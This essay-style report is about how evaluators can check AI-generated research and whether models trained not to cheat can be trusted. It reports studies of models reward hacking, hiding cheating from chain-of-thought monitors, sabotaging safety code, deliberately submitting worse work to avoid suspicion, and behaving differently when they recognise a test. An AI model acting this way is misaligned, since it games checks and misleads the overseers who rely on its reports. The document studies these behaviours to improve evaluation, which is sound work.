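Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and raw logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and they supplied a script that reproduced every result. Neither a search for cheating nor a rerun of the code would have revealed that the conclusions in both papers didn't follow from the evidence.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and a reviewer would have to be very biased to give a good paper a 1.

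Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

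Experts can also judge whether a result is new, which a proof checker can't. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, immediately corrected them, explaining that the model had found existing solutions he didn't know about. In August 2026, every argument in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof, but experts who read the work told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

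Few experts can check such results, and they work slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Seven weeks after the release, mathematicians had not verified OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One specialist who uses the result said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

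### Can models check each other's work?

Models can check results more cheaply and quickly than experts can. The simplest method is critique, where one model looks for faults in another's work. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a judge who couldn't answer a hard question could still tell which side had the better argument.

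The best-known experiments on debate are from 2024. Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without the debate and 88% with it. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but when everyone had the same information, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

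These experiments used questions with known answers and models much weaker than today's, so they can't settle how debate would work on a research claim. The debaters' ability to quote the story may also matter, because a direct quotation gives the judge evidence beyond how convincing each side sounds.

More recent work on critique has produced similar results. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model makes several attempts at a task and then checks them itself. Where the attempts differ, it looks for evidence in the working environment, for instance by running something and observing the result. It also challenges answers that all the attempts share. On five benchmarks and with two models, this method picked better answers than the others tested. Revising the work in light of the evidence raised the average score by more than six points over a single attempt.

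The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had their own AI reviewing program. It never recommended acceptance, however often they revised, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers deserved to be rejected, so a program that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Testing whether the program can recognise good research would require giving it good papers to review.

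The agents also used the reviews badly. The most serious faults were mixed with minor ones in a long list, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The shared blind spots that weaken AI-generated research also weaken critique by AI models. If a critic misses 20 of 100 errors, a second critic that is equally good and fully independent would catch 16 of those 20. But if neither model can recognise 15 of the 20, the second critic catches only about four and leaves 16. Adding more critics of the same kind won't help with those 15, and neither will a debate if both debaters and the judge hold the same false belief. A critic is therefore most useful when it suggests a test that someone can run, because the result doesn't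 depend on what the models believe.

### When checking is harder than doing the work

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that checking a solution is no longer easier than finding one when AI coding agents do the work, contrary to what people have long assumed. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, says that producing a complicated program has become easy, and that it is harder to check whether the program does what the user wanted. Users often can't say exactly what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

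Checks differ in whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the user's intention they cover, and how well they resist gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert review covers much of the user's intention and resists gaming well, but it costs too much to use on everything.

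The team also tried to improve the checks used in training. They removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests didn't match the instructions, and they monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and anyone who looked only at that total would have thought training had gone worse. Like other detection rates, the 0.56% is a lower bound on hacking.

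How well the argument applies outside coding depends on the field. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Checking was quicker than finding, at least for the part Lean could check. In AI research, where most claims have no formal statement, the Qwen Team's view seems right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also finds that verifying what agents do is often a bigger obstacle than their ability.

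The October release illustrates the difference in speed between producing results and checking them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

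### How much can a spot check tell?

Evaluators who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose they pick 30 results at random from a large collection, check each one thoroughly and find no cheating. The reasoning is the same as for a sample of transcripts: if a share p of all the results involved cheating, the chance of seeing none in n checks would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

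p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 clean checks, up to about 9.5% of the results could still be the product of cheating. To get that limit below 1%, the evaluators need 299 clean checks. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives the approximate limit.

These figures assume that the check always recognises cheating. If it recognises only half, the rate that remains plausible doubles.

| Clean checks | Highest plausible rate if the check recognises all cheating | If it recognises half |
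|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

If a check can't detect a certain kind of cheating, passing it is no evidence that such cheating is absent, however many results pass. It is therefore usually better to replicate 30 results than to skim 299.

If one of the 30 results involved cheating, the highest plausible rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%. A small batch needs fewer checks because the evaluators examine a good part of it. For a batch of 722, about 225 checks that find no cheating are enough to bring the highest plausible rate below 1%.

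A spot check needs a random sample that the agent can't predict. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, or 0.4%, but the share that are wrong is unknown because nobody has checked them all. Buzzard's 30 weren't a spot check either, because he chose them for being in his field and was also judging how relevant they were.

A random sample is also a poor way to check a single important result. If a decision depends on one manuscript among 722, a sample of 30 will leave it out 96% of the time. Evaluators should check all of the most important results in full and a random sample of the rest.

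### Checking one suspect claim

An invented example shows how to combine these checks. An agent reports that its new training method halves a model's deceptive answers. An LLM judge marked 20% of the model's answers to 1,000 test questions as deceptive before training and 10% after. The developer wants to use the method, but the agent has cheated before.

The evaluators first write down what the claim means: which model and what kinds of question it covers, what counts as deceptive, and how small an effect would count as failure. If they wait, they may be tempted to adjust the definition to suit the result.

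Reviewers next run the checks that take an hour or two. They recalculate both percentages from the saved answers. If the numbers don't match the report, the claim has no support and they can stop. They also count how many methods the agent tried, since the best of 50 will probably look better than it is. They can then ask a model from another company to list ways the result could be wrong, with a test for each.

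Then people read answers from both versions of the model, without knowing which version wrote them or what the judge decided. The judge passed 900 of the new version's answers. If people read 30 of these, chosen at random, and find no deception, up to 9.5% of the 900 could still be deceptive. That would put the new version's true rate of deception as high as 18.6%, so almost the whole improvement could be a mistake by the judge. If they read 299 and find none, the true rate could be at most about 11%.

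They have to do the same for the old version, to see whether the judge treats the two differently. If the judge misses a fifth of the deception in both, the real rates are 25% and 12.5%, and the method still halves deception. If the judge misses a larger share in the new version, the method may have taught the model to deceive in ways the judge doesn't notice. People may also find that the new version is vague or refuses to answer. In that case it gives fewer deceptive answers only because it says less, and the developer has to decide whether that is worth having.

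The evaluators now look for a shortcut by running an LLM monitor over the transcripts and searching the training data for copies of the test questions. Finding copies would show that the original figures are unreliable, but not that the method is useless. Either way, the evaluators then repeat the experiment with every known shortcut removed.

A separate team, working from the written description and using its own code, tests the two versions of the model on the original questions and on 1,000 new ones written by someone who hasn't seen the originals. With that many answers, the measured difference between the versions has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

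| Deceptive answers, without and with the method | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% on both sets of questions | The effect doesn't depend on the agent's code, its questions or a known shortcut |
| 20% and 16% on both sets | The method probably helps, but by much less than half |
| 20% and 10% on the original questions, 20% and 20% on the new ones | The method suits the original questions and doesn't carry over |
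| 20% and 20% on both sets | The original result came from the agent's code, a shortcut or luck, or the description leaves out something essential |

In the last case, the team can run the agent's code with the shortcut blocked. If the effect returns, either the description was incomplete or the code does something the agent didn't mention, and comparing the two programs should show which.

The experts come last because their time is the most expensive and most bad claims will have failed by then. They decide whether the test questions give the model a real reason to deceive and whether the result applies to other models or situations, but they don't need to recheck the numbers. If the questions are all about trivia, the experts might approve the claim for trivia but reject it as evidence about a model reporting on its own safety research. The developer could still use the method, but would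 need a new experiment before relying on the model's reports on that research.

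## If models are trained not to cheat, can evaluators trust the results?

Checking a suspect claim this thoroughly takes a lot of work, and evaluators could do less of it if developers trained models not to cheat. Developers are trying to, and monitors detect cheating less often in some newer models. But training meant to reduce cheating can also teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to catch, so a low detected rate could mean either that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

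### How training strengthens cheating

Reinforcement learning reinforces any attempt that passes, including cheating, so a rare habit of cheating can quickly become common. As a simplified example, suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating passes 90% of the time, and honest work passes 30% of the time. If each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of cheating triple every round, and the share of attempts with cheating rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21% and then 45%. On harder tasks, where honest work passes only 10% of the time, the share reaches 45% after two rounds. In real training, the model also gets better at honest work, which slows this process.

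*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes attempts to stop a coding model from cheating during training. The training tasks came from public software projects in which programmers had already fixed the bugs, so the team removed the known ways of finding the fix in a project's history. As the model became more capable, it found other ways. The team couldn't disconnect it from the network, because agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked commands that looked like attempts to download the original project and told the model that these commands were prohibited.

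The model learned to retrieve the answers when there was no block, but with the block it learned to work for longer, and its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The team read transcripts by hand and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating, but they did not report an error rate for this check.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, also describes cheating during training when the project history was left open. The developer measured the cheating by counting certain commands in the transcripts. It then applied the standard fix and says it repeatedly confirmed that its own model didn't cheat. But the Qwen Team's model got around the standard protections by using other commands, so a count of known commands can fall to zero while the cheating continues.

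Cheating learned in training can also spread to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained three small open models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, then gave them ordinary programming problems. Reinforcement learning raised all three models' cheating rates on those problems, from 3% to 17% in Qwen3-8B. The models cheated on them by storing the answers to visible tests, a different trick from the one they had learned in training. A developer who closes one loophole may therefore still have a model that exploits others.

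### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat also learns worse behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could exploit.

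The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to deceive people about its goals and cooperate with made-up criminals, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage the code in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect. AISI is worried about this connection between cheating and sabotage. But the researchers had set the model up to cheat, so we can't infer from the 12% how often an ordinary model would attempt such sabotage.

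One fix, called inoculation prompting, is to add a line to the training prompts telling the model that the exploit is allowed. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The likely reason is that a model that cheats with permission isn't breaking any rule, so training doesn't teach it to break rules more generally. This only partly helps people who have to interpret test scores, because the method changes what the model learns from cheating but doesn't stop it from cheating.

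Later work found that the bad behaviour may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied inoculation prompting and two other fixes: mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. All three made models look well behaved on standard questions, but the models misbehaved again when the prompt contained a detail that resembled their training.

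In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. The model gave almost no harmful answers to general questions, but when the prompt told it to write its answers inside a code template, 22% of them were harmful. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that told it to do so. When they used the same prompt later, about 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Training the model on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, lowered this to about 12%.

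Some triggers would be very hard to guess. One inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, which suppressed a Hitler persona that the training data would otherwise have produced. A prompt telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

These were small, artificial experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues still think the fixes may be worth using, since they also reduce bad behaviour when a trigger is present. But to find the bad behaviour that remains, an evaluator has to test the model in situations that resemble its training, and usually only the developer knows what that training looked like. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly brought back suppressed behaviour were those that put the model in an internal state close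 to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. Evaluators might be able to use this to search for triggers, if the developer lets them examine the model's internal activity.

### Penalising what a monitor sees

Developers can also train against cheating directly by penalising the model when a monitor detects it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early warning about this in March 2025. Their model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. When they penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing such plans, but under strong enough pressure it kept cheating. They advised developers not to train against the chain of thought, at least for now.

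The earlier example, in which honest work passes 30% of the time and cheating passes 90%, helps explain why this happens. Now the developer adds a monitor and fails every run in which it catches cheating. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating, open cheating passes only 9% of the time, less often than honest work, so training gets rid of it. If the monitor catches only 10% of disguised cheating, disguised cheating still passes 81% of the time, so training makes it more common. Training can reinforce only what the model already does, so the model must disguise its cheating at least occasionally for this to happen. Once honest work passes more than 81% of the time, it succeeds more often than disguised cheating, so the danger is greatest on hard tasks.

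More recent results suggest that reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small open models on programming tasks. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it, and their written reasoning often hid it or presented it as its opposite. One model could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

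Larger models have also tried to avoid suspicion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote down its reasoning in that case. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that examined the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The chain of thought can therefore leave out something the model is taking into account, although being aware of a grader isn't cheating.

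### Two explanations for a lower rate

Suppose a monitor catches an older model cheating in 9% of runs and its successor in 1%. If there are no false alarms, the detected rate is the true cheating rate multiplied by the share of cheating that the monitor catches. The drop could therefore mean that the successor cheats less, that the monitor misses more of its cheating, or both.

| Model | True cheating rate | Share the monitor catches | Detected rate | Cheating it misses |
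|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% of runs |
| Successor that cheats less | 1.1% | 90% | 1% | 0.1% of runs |
| Successor that cheats less and hides it better | 3.3% | 30% | 1% | 2.3% of runs |
| Successor that only hides it better | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% of runs |

If the successor only got better at hiding its cheating, its score is less trustworthy than the older model's, even though evaluators detect much less cheating. Evaluators would wrongly count nine passes in every 100 runs, compared with one for the older model. Correcting for the monitor's error rate doesn't help if evaluators measured that rate on the older model.

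An evaluator who first thought the successor was equally likely to be cheating less or hiding its cheating should still think so after seeing the monitor's 1%, because they would see that figure in either case. Evidence that doesn't come from the monitor is more useful. For example, closing every known loophole and rerunning the tasks would lower the score by at most 0.1 points if the successor really cheats less, but by up to nine points if it only hides its cheating. This test works only for loopholes the evaluator knows about.

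Detected rates of cheating are now very low for some new models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results from the security start-up Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. It's reasonable to think some developers have trained their models better, because a gap this large would be odd if every developer's models were just getting better at hiding their cheating. But the rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5's rate was about 11% on *CheatBench* and about 30% on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs.

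*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by one of the people behind that benchmark, describes how easily a reader can mistake hidden cheating for honesty. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments, and averaged about 10% overall. The grader still marked some runs as cheating, and on a quick reading these looked like grading mistakes, because the model's account of its work seemed innocent. A closer look showed that the account was wrong. It gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the model's code, and the difference mattered. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

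### Is open misconduct reassuring?

This puzzle explains why METR found some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but fairly openly, and OpenAI detected it and told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. It gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its models closely when staff use them, sharing incidents with METR, and not training against the chain of thought.

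METR added that it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Its reasons for suspecting this were that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and that METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment.

Evidence can still reassure METR, even though it would worry about a model that misbehaves and also about one that doesn't. METR took reassurance from evidence that detection was working, and a developer can provide such evidence in other ways, for example by showing that its monitors catch misconduct that testers have planted. A model that behaves well under monitors known to work should reassure everyone. METR's argument also allows that misconduct may become rare because developers have got better at training. METR says only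 that it couldn't tell from outside whether that was the reason.

The argument is weaker when it moves from cheating to worse behaviour. A model may cheat openly because it sees nothing wrong with what it is doing. AISI found that models often said a task allowed what they had done. A model trying to gain power would have a much better reason to hide its actions. Catching a lot of careless cheating therefore shows that monitors can catch careless behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a careful model.

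There was already a sign that Sol might be revealing less than its predecessor. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that also had early access, found that Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. As before, there are two possible explanations. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down.

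### What do models do when they recognise a test?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. People usually worry that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. In *CheatBench*, models that said they suspected a trap didn't cheat less than the others, but Fable 5.2 may be the first exception. peralice added one line to the prompt in an environment with a planted shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

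OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), all six models did worse in a safety evaluation than in similar situations in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The evaluation tested whether an agent heeds the warnings it comes across while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

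In 57–84% of test cases, compared with 5–24% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. But performance didn't change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated. When they also told the models what the test was for, performance rose if the stated purpose was correct and fell if it was wrong.

The models' own guesses show the same pattern. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 23% when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and deliberately ignored it.

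This may explain the Fable 5.2 result too. The added line told the model that the benchmark measured agent *behaviour*, which nearly tells it the right answer. A line saying only that the model was being tested might have had less effect.

Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only roughly, and their sample was small, with six models from one company. Still, a model that changes its behaviour when it detects a test can look either better or worse than it is, depending on what it infers the evaluator wants. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour. OpenAI now plans to track the difference between the two directly.

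*How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes OpenAI's wider approach. The company uses fixed tests, monitors models during training and real use, and has auditors search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at recognising tests from clues such as inconsistent tool replies or obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can contain clues that they are tests.

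OpenAI's audits use AI agents with a lot of computing power. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up records without telling the user. These audits can find failures that a fixed test doesn't cover, but if they find nothing, an outsider still has to ask how thorough they were.

Anthropic has similar doubts about its own tests. In its 2026 risk report, the company said models might recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but it accepts that its methods for measuring whether models know they are being tested are imperfect.

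### Is the model working for the grader?

A reward-seeker is a model that does whatever it thinks will score well. It behaves like an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what different people value and what different systems reward. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership values honesty. In the other set, these are reversed. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following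 the grader.

The documents had to describe two opposing authorities because, in early experiments, a model that learned one authority's preferences tended to generalize them to the others. The researchers used training rather than a line in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a line as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one of their examples.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

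| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would be rewarded. When it believed that graders reward honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. An evaluator who tested it under that condition would see a fairly honest model, and a better one than the earlier version.

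Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority. They also found that reward hacking and reward-seeking occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. These results show why training against cheating might fail. A reward-seeker may learn only which kinds of cheating the grader penalises, instead of learning not to cheat, as the developer intends. The results don't show how a released model behaves after safety training.

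### What outside evaluators need to see

METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has become honest or has learned to evade monitoring, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Training records would show what the developer penalised. If it penalised admissions of cheating in the chain of thought, their absence is very little evidence that the model has stopped cheating. Saved versions of the model from different stages of training would be more useful. An evaluator could run them on tasks that contain a planted shortcut and automatically record its use. If later versions use the shortcut less and also write fewer plans to use it, the training probably worked. If only the written plans disappear, the model still uses the shortcut but has stopped writing about it.

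Evaluators also need the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI gave METR Sol's raw reasoning, but AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models. Records of incidents inside the company matter because they come from real work, where models are less likely to think they are being tested.

Developers have begun to give outside assessors more access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the assessors can get saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with OpenAI's researchers, depending on the assessment.

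Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These questions cover most of what someone would need to know to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project in which Transluce staff will investigate how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

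Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The agreements provide less access. An assessor who sees only what OpenAI considers relevant can miss a problem that nobody at OpenAI has noticed.

Assessors also can't publish everything they learn. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for that purpose.

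Apollo's terms are more explicit. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a team had penalised models for admitting to cheating, and Apollo found no record of this. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.
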